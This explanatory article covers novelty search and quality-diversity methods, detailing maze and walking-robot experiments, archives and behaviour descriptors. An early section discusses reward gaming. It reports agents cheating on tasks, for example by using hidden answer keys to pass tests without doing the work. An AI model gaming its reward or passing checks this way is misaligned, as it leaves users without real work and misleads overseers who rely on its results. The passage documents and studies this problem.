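# Training for novelty and diversity instead of task success: novelty search, quality-diversity methods and reward gaming

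## What does it mean to train a system without a task reward?

Novelty search, quality-diversity search and curiosity-driven learning train an artificial agent by rewarding it for behaving differently from what came before. Ordinary training scores an agent on how well it does a task and adjusts the agent to raise that score. These methods replace the task score with a measure of difference, or use the two together. Novelty search began in 2008 in research on simulated evolution. Roboticists then used the idea to build collections of varied movements, and developers of language models have recently adopted it because ordinary training tends to make a model's answers similar.

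### Policies, rewards and two ways to train

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it senses. In a robot vacuum cleaner, the policy takes in readings from bump sensors and a camera and outputs commands to the wheels. In a language model, it takes in the text so far and outputs the next word or piece of a word. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network behaves.

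A task reward is a score for how well a behaviour achieves a given task, such as the weight of dirt collected in ten minutes or the share of a program's tests that pass. The training procedure uses this score to select which changes to keep. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows from natural selection, call the score fitness. Someone has to write it as a formula or code, and most problems with it arise because what they wrote differs from what they wanted.

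An evolutionary algorithm raises the score by trial and selection. It keeps a population of policies, perhaps a few hundred, and makes altered copies by slightly changing some weights at random or by mixing the weights of two parents. It then runs and scores each copy, keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round, and discards the rest. The algorithm needs no information about why a policy scored well.

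Reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy. The agent acts and receives rewards during the run or at its end, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to a higher total reward more probable. If r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the rewards at each step of a run, training aims to increase the expected value of their sum.

Neither procedure depends on what the score measures. Mechanically, training without a task reward only means replacing that reward with some other number and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

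### Why the task reward causes trouble

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. The robot might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt again, without end. The example is useful because nothing in it malfunctions. The robot collects a lot of dirt, as the reward specifies, but the owner wanted a clean floor, which the reward doesn't measure.

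Reward gaming means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designers intended. It is also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) collects cases from many earlier lists. It counts only behaviour that is clearly a hack as gaming, and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. The list covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, as one would expect, since both increase whatever score they are given.

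The problem is no longer limited to toy examples. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests on AI models, showed that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, compared with 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the tracker, gave a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

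Models cheat partly because of how developers now train them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* explains that many of the recent gains in reasoning have come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards a model for reaching a measurable outcome. A model can also reach that outcome by using a hidden answer key. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan gives a similar explanation: if training rewards a model whenever its work passes a test, the model may find ways to pass that leave the real work undone.

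One response is to write a better reward, but for many tasks, such as answering medical questions helpfully, nobody can write a usable formula. Developers of language models therefore learn the reward from people. They show a person two outputs for the same request, ask which is better, and collect many such choices. They then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give each output a number, so that the preferred output in each pair tends to get the higher one. A wider gap between the two numbers means a more confident prediction of which output a person would choose. Finally, they train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's number as the reward.

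Learning a reward from human judgements fits what Ecoffet and colleagues describe as a central aim of AI safety research, to align a system's incentives explicitly with human ones. But the learned reward only approximates what people want. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), summarising the International AI Safety Report, notes that human judgements vary and contain errors. Hard enough training can also steer a policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

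### Scoring difference instead

Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets no reward for picking up dirt. After each ten-minute run, the trainer records the robot's stopping point in the flat as two coordinates and compares it with those of other runs. A run that ends behind the sofa, where no earlier run ended, gets a high score, while the fortieth run to end against the kitchen door gets a score close to zero.

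The two coordinates are a behaviour descriptor, the short list of numbers a method uses to record what a system did. (Much of the literature says "behaviour characterisation".) The score is a novelty score, which measures how far a descriptor lies from its nearest neighbours among past and present behaviours. An archive stores past behaviours and grows as the search goes on.

Under this scheme the robot gains nothing from a clean floor, and it gains nothing from a punctured bag either, because the dirt in the bag does not affect the coordinates.

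Novelty search compares the behaviours of networks rather than their weights. Lehman and Stanley (2008), who introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, explain that the number of possible networks is effectively infinite, while the number of places a robot can end up is limited. Thousands of different networks drive the robot into the same corner. A search that rewarded new weights would count each of these networks as new, and could go on forever without the robot doing anything it had not done before. The descriptor treats them all as one behaviour, so only the first few to reach that corner earn much reward.

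A person chooses the descriptor, and the method depends heavily on that choice. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as a selection of the features that interest the experimenter, most often a record of an agent's actions over time and sometimes another feature such as the shape of its body. If the trainer had recorded the robot's average speed instead of its stopping place, the same algorithm would have produced a range of slow and fast robots, possibly all in the same corner. Lehman and Stanley wrote that the measure of novelty must suit the domain, just as a fitness function must, and they did not present novelty search as easier to set up than a search with a goal. A system trained without a task reward therefore still has a designer who decides what counts, but the designer chooses which differences matter rather than which results are good.

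Methods that reward difference fall into three families.

- **Novelty only.** Novelty search is the main example. The novelty score alone decides which policies reproduce. The experimenter may check now and then whether some policy happens to have solved a task, but the check has no influence on the search.
- **Novelty with quality.** Quality-diversity methods, such as MAP-Elites, bring a score for performance back, but they let a policy compete only against others that behave similarly. With the vacuum cleaner, one could divide the flat into squares and keep, for each square, the policy that gets there on the least battery. The product is a whole collection of solutions, each good of its kind.
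- **Intrinsic rewards.** These belong to reinforcement learning. The agent's own experience supplies the reward, with no task involved. A vacuum cleaner might carry a small model that predicts the next camera image, and its reward might be the size of the error, so that unfamiliar rooms pay and familiar ones do not. Researchers often add such a reward to a task reward when the latter comes too rarely to learn from.

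Quality-diversity search differs from a plain sum of novelty and performance because it compares each policy's performance only with that of policies that behave similarly. A plain sum, as Pugh and colleagues point out, still compares performance across all policies, which draws the search towards the region where scores are highest. Quality-diversity search treats all regions of the space of behaviours as equally worth filling. The policy that reaches the far end of the hallway therefore keeps its place even if it uses five times as much battery power as the one that stops by the charging dock.

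### From artificial life to novelty search

The idea of searching without a goal predates 2008. It comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, and in particular from work on open-ended evolution, which tries to reproduce the way natural evolution keeps producing new forms. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1991, is the standard example. Ray put a hand-written, self-copying program into a shared computer memory and let the copies mutate. The only "goals" were to survive and replicate. Ecoffet and colleagues recount that parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

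Later artificial worlds such as PolyWorld and Geb worked on the same principle. Geb passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution, but Lehman and Stanley judged that neither it nor its rivals approached the diversity and complexity of nature. Many in the field concluded that the simulated worlds needed more lifelike detail. Lehman and Stanley instead built on Russell Standish's remark that the issue comes down to when an evolutionary system will continue to produce novel forms, and proposed rewarding novel forms directly. This would remove the need to build a world, since novelty can be defined for a robot in a maze as well as for a digital organism. They acknowledged that this was a weaker notion of open-endedness than the usual one, which requires a steady supply of traits useful to their bearers.

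They also had a reason from machine learning. A reward for getting closer to a goal can lead a search into a dead end, a problem known as deception. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a simulated two-legged walker that at first falls over on every attempt. If its legs begin to swing better, its score for walking doesn't improve, even though the better swing is a stepping stone, an intermediate behaviour from which walking can be reached. A search for novelty would keep the better swing simply because it is different. They tried the idea on two mazes. In the harder one, the search for novelty found the exit in nearly every run, while the same algorithm rewarded for closeness to the exit nearly always failed.

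Deception is a different fault from gaming. A deceptive reward gives its highest score to the right behaviour, such as a robot reaching the exit of the maze, but following increases in the score can lead the search away from that behaviour. In gaming, the highest score goes to the wrong behaviour, as when a punctured bag scores higher than a clean floor. Lehman and Stanley dropped the task reward to escape deception, and their maze result does not settle whether dropping it also helps against gaming.

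### A claim in two parts

Training without a task reward might help with reward gaming, because a system can't game a task score that doesn't exist. But it may not do much good, because it also gives people less control over what the system learns. Pugh and colleagues, who work in the field, write that the turn away from objectives gives up "the ability to specify up front what is good and what is bad". The claim to be tested is that dropping the task reward removes both what a system could game and the pressure towards the behaviour people want.

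A novelty score is still a number that training pushes up. It is computed from a descriptor that a person chose, and it may have loopholes. Training for novelty can also produce task success. Robots trained this way in a maze reached the exit, even though they were not rewarded for approaching it.

This question matters to several groups. Roboticists want a collection of different gaits that all work well, so that a damaged robot can switch to another one. Developers of language models want varied answers without a drop in quality. The stakes may be larger for safety researchers, because some of their colleagues hope to use open-ended search to invent new learning algorithms and even general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that the reward in such a search is often only a guess about which pressures will lead to a good outcome, and they suspect that this makes the products of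 the search harder to control than those of a search with a stated goal.

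## How does novelty search work, and why can it beat a direct search for the goal?

Deception is the problem that led Lehman and Stanley to novelty search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they give a practical test for it. A problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They blame the reward, because a better algorithm that follows the same misleading score may still end up in the wrong place.

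Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but only tightens the tube. To get free, a person first has to push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would penalise this stepping stone. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) gives another example, the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. If the score is the number of squares visited, a tour of 63 squares gets almost full marks, but the complete tour may look nothing like it.

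Evolutionary algorithms are prone to this trouble because they mostly try slight changes to what they already have. If every slight change to the best policy lowers its score, selection throws the changes away and the population stays where it is. Such a policy is a local optimum. Suppose a robot has to reach a point behind a wall, and its score is 300 minus its final distance from that point. One corridor runs straight towards the goal and stops 30 units short. The corridor that actually gets there begins by leading away. A robot in the dead end scores 270, while a robot that has learned to take the first bend of the right corridor might finish 150 units away and score 150. The algorithm breeds from the robot in the dead end. (This isn't gaming, since the top score still belongs to a robot that reaches the goal.)

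Researchers also reward stepping stones by training a system on a series of graded tasks, but they have to know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, doubt that anyone can know them for an ambitious goal, and point to Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A user picks some pictures, the software makes altered copies, and other users can continue from whatever that user publishes. People have bred recognisable cars, faces and butterflies this way, but the close ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else. When researchers set finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not effectively evolve them again. Picbreeder's history shows that stepping stones can look unlike the result, but it doesn't show that a blind search for novelty would find them, because people with taste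 did the selecting.

### The algorithm step by step

Novelty search keeps every new kind of behaviour as a possible stepping stone. A round goes like this:

1. Make altered copies of the current policies and run each of them, for example by putting a simulated robot in a maze for a fixed time.
2. Record a behaviour descriptor for each run, such as the robot's end position.
3. Compute each policy's novelty score by comparing its descriptor with those in the current population and the archive.
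4. Add the policy to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Select the policies with the highest novelty scores as parents.
6. Stop if some policy has reached the goal, and otherwise return to step 1.

The goal appears only in the last step, as a test for stopping.

The novelty score a policy needs to enter the archive changes during the search. In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley started this threshold at 3.0. They lowered it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations (runs of single policies) passed without an addition, and raised it by 20% if more than four policies entered over the same period. Every policy also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

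### The novelty score

The novelty score of a policy x is the mean distance from its descriptor to the k nearest others:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x in the population and archive combined, and dist is the distance between two descriptors. The experimenter sets k; Lehman and Stanley used 15.

If k = 2, distance is measured in a straight line, and the stored end points are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (5,5), then a new robot that stops at (6,5) scores about 3.70. Its nearest neighbour, (5,5), is 1 away and the next, (1,1), is √41 ≈ 6.40 away, so the average is (1 + 6.40)/2 ≈ 3.70. Another robot that stops at (0.5,0.5) scores about 0.71, because it is that far from each of the four points clustered around it.

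With k = 1, the two robots would have scored 1.00 and 0.71, almost the same, although one has reached a nearly empty part of the map. With a larger k, the score reflects how crowded the neighbourhood is and depends less on one chance neighbour. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) tried values of k from 1 to 199 on six mazes. For each type of archive they tested, k = 15 gave the best success rate or one statistically indistinguishable from it.

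The choice of distance matters too. *Abandoning Objectives* used squared distance for its maze, although the 2008 paper described plain distance and reported the same results. Squaring would change the two scores in the example from 3.70 and 0.71 to 21 and 0.5, which greatly increases the reward for getting far from everything else.

If we now store the point (6,5) and another robot stops there, its nearest neighbours are at distances 0 and 1, so it scores 0.50, less than the robot in the crowded square. The same behaviour has lost most of its score because an earlier robot already stopped there. Lehman and Stanley use this property to answer the objection that novelty is just another objective. An objective in the usual sense defines a region that the search should move towards, while novelty favours no fixed region and changes as the search goes on.

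The method has changed little since. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same mean distance, and an archive with a threshold, to generate varied test problems for optimisation algorithms.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm for neural networks. NEAT starts with simple networks, and its mutations can add nodes, add connections or change weights. It gives each new part a historical label so it can match corresponding parts when combining two parents. It also groups networks into species by their shared history and reduces competition between species, which gives a newly enlarged network time to adjust before it competes fully with older ones.

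The networks steered a simulated robot that had six sensors for the distance to walls and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. The robot had this compass in every version of the experiment, so it could sense the goal even under novelty search, which did not reward it for approaching the goal.

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a robot's policy in two mazes: by how close the robot ended to the goal, by how new its end position was, and at random. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the medium maze, the robot had to weave through part of a harder route before it got closer to the goal than it could in a dead end. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through areas much farther from the goal before it could find the way. All other settings were the same. Each method had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and a robot that finished within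 five units of the goal counted as a solution.

| Result | Novelty search | Task reward | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: mean evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked about as well as assigning scores at random. Novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations in its 39 successful runs, a small part of the budget.

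The comparison is fairly clean because both rewards used only the robot's end position. It also shows that variety among networks is not enough. NEAT already protects different kinds of network from one another, but it still got stuck with the task reward, because networks with very different wiring can steer the robot into the same dead end. Novelty search also produced smaller solutions in the medium maze, with an average of 24.6 connections, compared with 66.7 for the task reward.

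But Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the 39 to 3 result doesn't show how the methods compare on an ordinary problem. In a companion chapter, they ran each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes, using a short evolved program in place of the neural network. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either the task reward or random selection, and it benefited more from extra generations. All three methods got worse as the route to the goal grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 steps.

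### What the archive does

Lehman and Stanley included the archive as a memory. Without it, a population could leave one part of the maze and later be rewarded for going back. They also found that the memory need not be long. When they capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant change in speed.

Later work suggests that the usual explanation is incomplete. Gomes and colleagues got better results by filling the archive with randomly chosen policies than by storing the most novel ones. With k = 5 and no archive, novelty search had a success rate not significantly below that of the best version with an archive.

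In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that a large archive can send a search back to areas it has already explored, and that this often helps. Some new behaviours may be reachable only by a rare mutation from one particular place, so the search has to return there often enough for the mutation to occur. They showed the effect on a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Their distance measure and mutations favoured the outer end, and without an archive the population got trapped there. With an unlimited archive, stored points piled up at the outer end until the middle was less crowded, and the population moved back inwards. It kept moving out and in, by smaller amounts each time, and covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small for this, and the search succeeded consistently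 only with more than 1,000.

Both results can be right. In a walled maze, the current population may be spread out enough to show where the gaps are. A search that is strongly biased in one direction needs a longer record to correct that bias.

### A robot that learns to walk

A maze suits novelty search because its walls limit where a robot can stop. Lehman and Stanley therefore tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. It had six joint movements and only two sensors, which detected whether each foot was touching the ground. A run ended early if the robot fell. Early policies nearly always fall, and a task reward favours the one that falls the farthest, which may be a lunge that no small change can turn into a walk.

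The task reward was the squared distance from the start. Novelty search instead rewarded a new way of falling as much as a new way of walking. Its descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so two robots that ended at the same place could still count as different if they got there in different ways.

Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the task reward. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the task reward. Only three of the 50 task-reward runs got beyond four metres. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while over 40% of the task-reward runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

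The results of novelty search also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres compared with 1.04 for the direct search. Someone who needs one good walker might have to run novelty search several times, and would have to measure distance to find the best robot, because the novelty score does not identify it.

This evidence is weaker than the maze result for two reasons. First, the descriptor contained timing information that the task reward lacked. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding timing to the task reward would have favoured one style of walking, which is reasonable, but the methods still differed in more than the presence of a goal. Second, distance and novelty overlap in this task. On open ground, a robot that gets farther than any before it has necessarily ended somewhere new, so the novelty score indirectly rewards long walks.

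This overlap is part of how the method works. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, recommend a descriptor that matches what people expect of the robot. A robot's end position in a maze is suitable because reaching many positions takes some navigation skill. If the descriptor were the direction the robot faced at the end, the robot could produce every possible value by turning on the spot.

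### Is it just exhaustive search?

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search does not simply try everything until it finds the goal, because it compares behaviours rather than networks, and the walls and the robot's body keep the number of behaviours manageable. These limits matter a great deal, since novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of the hard maze.

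Lehman and Stanley also argue that novelty search goes through behaviours in a useful order, from simple to complex. NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviours. Once the simple ways of hitting a wall are no longer new, the search rewards robots that avoid walls, which takes a more capable network. They give the example of a program that learns checkers against a world-class opponent. It loses every early game, so a reward for winning can't guide its learning. Novelty search would reward it for losing in new ways, and they suggest it would find a way to win once those ran out.

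The random-selection runs are the simplest check on the objection. They used the same mutations, networks and budget as novelty search but did not favour new behaviours. They solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39, so trying many networks is clearly not enough to explain novelty search's success. However, this control does not rule out that novelty search works by visiting every behaviour, which might take little computation when the descriptor is just a point on a small map.

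Lehman and Stanley tested that possibility with a much longer descriptor, recording the robot's position 200 times during each run to give 400 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible descriptors, far too many for any search to list. Novelty search still found the way through the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance. If it had to work through the space one behaviour at a time, it should have got lost among variations of the same useless drive.

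Lehman and Stanley attribute this result to NEAT's progression from simple networks to complex ones. An erratic path with no pattern generally takes a more complicated network, so NEAT reaches such paths late. The robot's limited movement probably helps too. It can't jump across the maze between recordings, so nearly all of the 10⁴⁰⁰ descriptors describe paths that no robot could drive. The experiment shows that novelty search can work with a long descriptor when physical limits rule out most of the possibilities, but not that it can cope with any space of 400 dimensions.

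They also made the descriptor cruder by laying a grid over the hard maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, ranging from two squares by two to an extremely fine one. Of 960 runs, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Runs with the worst grid, which was four by four and allowed 16 possible behaviours, needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure. Novelty search seems to work as long as the descriptor distinguishes behaviours that are far apart in the maze. Most runs failed when the descriptor was the task score, which treats places far apart in the maze as identical if they are the same distance from the goal.

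Later work seems to weaken the claim about NEAT's ordering. Starting with small networks may help, but novelty search evidently works without it. Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference between NEAT and a simple genetic algorithm with networks of fixed size, once they had tuned the mutation rate of each. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) used novelty search to train a network with over four million parameters, which took an image of the hard maze as input and reached the goal.

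Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like a uniform random search among behaviours. This is useful because an algorithm can't pick behaviours directly. It can only change the weights of a robot's network and see what the robot does, and random weights may produce the same few behaviours over and over. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) tested novelty search on reservoir computers, which are networks where training adjusts only the output connections. With the same number of evaluations, novelty search found a wider range of behaviours than random sampling of settings, and covered it more evenly. Random sampling had more difficulty as the networks grew.

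Doncieux and colleagues offer a further explanation for the even coverage. If a policy's mutated copies all behave as it does, they soon fill the same area and their novelty scores fall. A policy whose copies behave in widely different ways is more likely to have descendants in empty areas. Selection for novelty should therefore favour policies that produce varied offspring, a property called evolvability. To test this, they made 5,000 mutated copies of a policy in the hard maze and counted how many of 2,500 grid squares the copies reached. Under novelty search, this count rose and stayed high long after the population had spread to the edges of the maze. The search therefore also gets better at producing new behaviours, which would not happen if it simply listed possibilities.

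### Other ways past a deceptive reward

Novelty search can beat a direct search for the goal when the task score is misleading and the descriptor separates the stepping stones. Even then, a search need not abandon the goal. Boldi and colleagues kept it but split the score into parts. Their robot earned a reward at each step for moving closer to the goal, and they added up these rewards separately for different areas of the maze. They then chose each parent by lexicase selection. This method puts the partial scores in random order, keeps only the robots that do best on the first, then the best of those on the next, and so on until one is left. A robot that makes excellent progress in one area can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor.

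This method failed to get through a deceptive maze when it used a single total score. It succeeded when the score was split into several parts, and it found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method. Splitting the score by area gives the algorithm information about where the robot has been, much as a descriptor would. But splitting it by stretches of time, which needs no map, was competitive on the same maze. Much of the trouble with deceptive rewards may therefore come from reducing everything a robot does to one number. Boldi and colleagues did not test their method against pure novelty search, so their result does not show which is better.

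Novelty search sometimes works better when combined with the task reward. In six mazes tested by Gomes and colleagues, two methods that combined them solved the task more often than novelty search alone. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives. When a map contains large areas irrelevant to the goal, novelty search puts much of its effort into exploring them, and even an imperfect task score can redirect some of that effort toward the goal.

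More novelty also does not guarantee a better search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which language models write the new candidate solutions. Neither the candidates' average novelty nor their novelty in the first generation predicted how well a search ended up. How often a search improved on its best solution so far was a strong predictor. These searches had a task score to follow, so the finding does not contradict the maze results, where following the score was the problem.

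## When does novelty search miss the behaviour its users want?

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs without any reward for approaching the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The robot could now leave the maze and drive across the empty ground outside, and the novelty score rewarded it for doing so.

Novelty search clearly missed the behaviour its users wanted here. Training on the task reward solved the same open maze in 2 of 100 runs, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, so this result doesn't support going back to the task reward.

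### Why open ground is a problem

In the enclosed maze, a robot has to avoid walls and turn corners to get anywhere new, so the novelty score rewards navigation without measuring it. On open ground, a robot can end somewhere new just by driving in a slightly different direction. Two robots that drive straight for 200 units on headings three degrees apart stop about 10 units apart, twice the distance at which a robot counts as having reached the goal. A tiny change to one weight might produce that difference, and it can raise the novelty score as much as learning to get round a corner inside the maze.

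Gomes and colleagues estimated how much of the space in four of their six mazes was irrelevant, meaning that a robot need not cross it to reach the goal. In the hard maze, only about 30% was irrelevant, so reaching a new area was often progress towards the goal. This makes the maze easy for novelty search, even though rewarding task success is misleading there. In a maze surrounded by unlimited space, 99.5% of the area the robot could reach was irrelevant.

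In *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty Search in Unconstrained Space*, Novak and Richmond-Crosset (2017) ran a small set of experiments in mazes with no outer boundary. Most of their novelty-search robots stopped fairly close to the start, although more distant end points would have scored higher. The researchers suggest that spreading outwards might take many thousands of generations, or that the robots' sensors gave useful information only near obstacles.

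Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks without physical limits, such as sorting patterns into categories. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways to label 1,000 pictures as cats or dogs, and nearly all of them are useless, so a search for new labellings would practically never run out of wrong ones.

### An equal share for every behaviour

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue in *Novelty search* that novelty search samples behaviours evenly in the long run. If so, regions of equal size get about the same number of policies. When the behaviours a user wants fill a share p of the space, about the same share of policies will show them, and finding the first takes about 1/p tries on average. A larger space therefore means a longer search if the region the user wants stays the same size.

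Suppose a robot can stop anywhere within 100 units of its starting point, and the target is a circle with a radius of 5 units. The target takes up 1/400 of the area the robot can reach. If the robot can stop anywhere within 1,000 units, that share drops to 1/40,000. Novelty search devotes no more than this share of the search to the target, whereas a task reward that worked well would concentrate the search around it.

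A real search can do worse than this because it takes time to approach even coverage. If coverage were even from the start, a run of 250,000 evaluations would produce about six successes at one part in 40,000. But a robot can cross open ground by driving straight, while it has to steer well to reach the far side of a maze, so the search is likely to cover the far side late. Salehi and colleagues trace uneven exploration partly to unsuitable measures of distance between behaviours and partly to the non-linear relation between a policy's weights and its behaviour.

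The descriptor determines what counts as even coverage. If a walking robot's descriptor is its end position, even coverage of a circle around the start favours long walks, because three quarters of the area, and so three quarters of the robots, lie beyond half the maximum distance. If the descriptor were how high the robot lifts its feet, even coverage would not favour long walks.

Wiegand finds in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that, in simplified versions of novelty search, the archive settles into an ε-net, a set of points spread out so that every possible behaviour lies within a distance ε of a stored one. Such an archive gives a useful overview of what a robot can do, but it may miss the particular behaviour a user wants. If the useful behaviours all lie in a region smaller than ε, the archive can contain behaviours close to that region but none inside it.

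### Which differences can a descriptor ignore?

A designer can shrink the space by choosing a descriptor that ignores some differences, but the result depends on which differences it ignores. When Lehman and Stanley used the task score as the descriptor, their search rewarded new distances from the goal instead of new places, and it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A direct search for the goal solved it in three or four (their paper gives both figures). Even their four-by-four grid was much more reliable than the task-score descriptor, though it was slow.

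The task score is far more precise than a grid square, but it can give the same value to places that differ in ways that matter for solving the maze. Stopping in a dead end 30 units from the goal counts as the same behaviour as reaching a bend in the right corridor that is also 30 units away. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, a robot that reaches the bend gets very little novelty reward. With the grid, only neighbouring places count as identical, so a robot is still rewarded for reaching a distant part of the maze.

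Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours does harm when it hides stepping stones. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, turn this into a more exact rule, which is to merge policies whose descendants have the same prospects. They define prospects through the probability Dₙ(x, y) that policy x has policy y as a descendant after n rounds of mutation. For n = 0, this is 1 if x and y are the same policy and 0 if they are not. For later rounds:

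Dₙ(x, y) = Σ Dₙ₋₁(x, z) × P(z → y)

The sum is over all policies z, and P(z → y) is the probability that mutation turns z into y. Summing Dₙ(x, y) over every policy y with a given task score gives the probability that x has a descendant with that score after n rounds. Two policies have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every score and every n.

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the rule on a 100-by-100 grid. A point started in one corner and had to reach the opposite corner, and a mutation could move it up to three squares along each axis. Novelty search needed an average of 63,440 evaluations when the descriptor was the point's position.

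The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so each square has the same prospects as its mirror image across that line. When Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along this diagonal, treating mirror images as the same behaviour, the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding it along the other diagonal reduced the number of behaviours by just as much, but the search reached the goal in only 6 of 70 runs. This second fold puts the goal corner on top of the starting corner, so a point that reaches the goal is treated the same as one that never left the start.

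Recording too much can also harm the search. Each policy in this experiment had three extra points that were irrelevant to the task. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations. Novelty search coped with the earlier 400-number descriptor in the hard maze, probably because the extra numbers gave it few irrelevant differences to explore. When Kistemaker and Whiteson recorded eight positions per run in that maze, the first seven were closely correlated with the last.

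Their experiments also suggest why the four-by-four grid was slow. When they grouped squares into blocks, the search needed more evaluations once a block was wider than the largest step a mutation could make. The search can't distinguish positions inside a block, so it moves at random until it leaves.

Designers can't apply the rule directly to a realistic task, because to work out a policy's prospects they would need to know the task scores of all its possible descendants. If they knew those scores, they wouldn't need to search. Intuition isn't always a good substitute. In the medium maze, a robot's final position was a better descriptor than eight positions along its route. In another maze, with many narrow corridors, the final position was substantially worse, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only speculate about why. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving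 the original problem.

### No reward for doing it well

Even with a good descriptor and a small space, novelty search does not reward a policy for doing its job well. A robot that falls clumsily can score as high as one that walks well, and a better gait raises the score only if it also produces a new descriptor. Suppose one robot staggers to a point four metres from the start, and a later robot walks smoothly to the same point using half the energy. If the descriptor records only the end point, the later robot will tend to score lower because the first robot has already reached that point.

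The maze results don't show this weakness because any robot that stopped within five units of the goal counted as a success. If the search continued after that, it would keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which Lehman and Stanley admit a human observer would find underwhelming. They suggest refining the most promising policies with a task reward. They also cite Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the task reward found more exact ones.

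Novelty search may work against robustness. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found that it favours policies whose offspring behave in varied ways. This helps exploration, but someone who wants a walking robot to keep walking after small changes to its network may prefer a policy whose offspring all behave alike.

### Where the task comes back in

When novelty search produces useful behaviour, it is partly because its users have built knowledge of the task into it, starting with their choice of descriptor. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's end position because the goal in the maze was to reach a certain place. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that a designer must know which features of behaviour affect success, but need not know how they affect it. Writing a task reward requires knowing both, so choosing a descriptor takes less knowledge of the task, but it still takes some.

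Gomes and colleagues mention methods that extract a descriptor automatically from a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. Such a descriptor requires less knowledge of the task, but the differences it records may not be the ones a user cares about.

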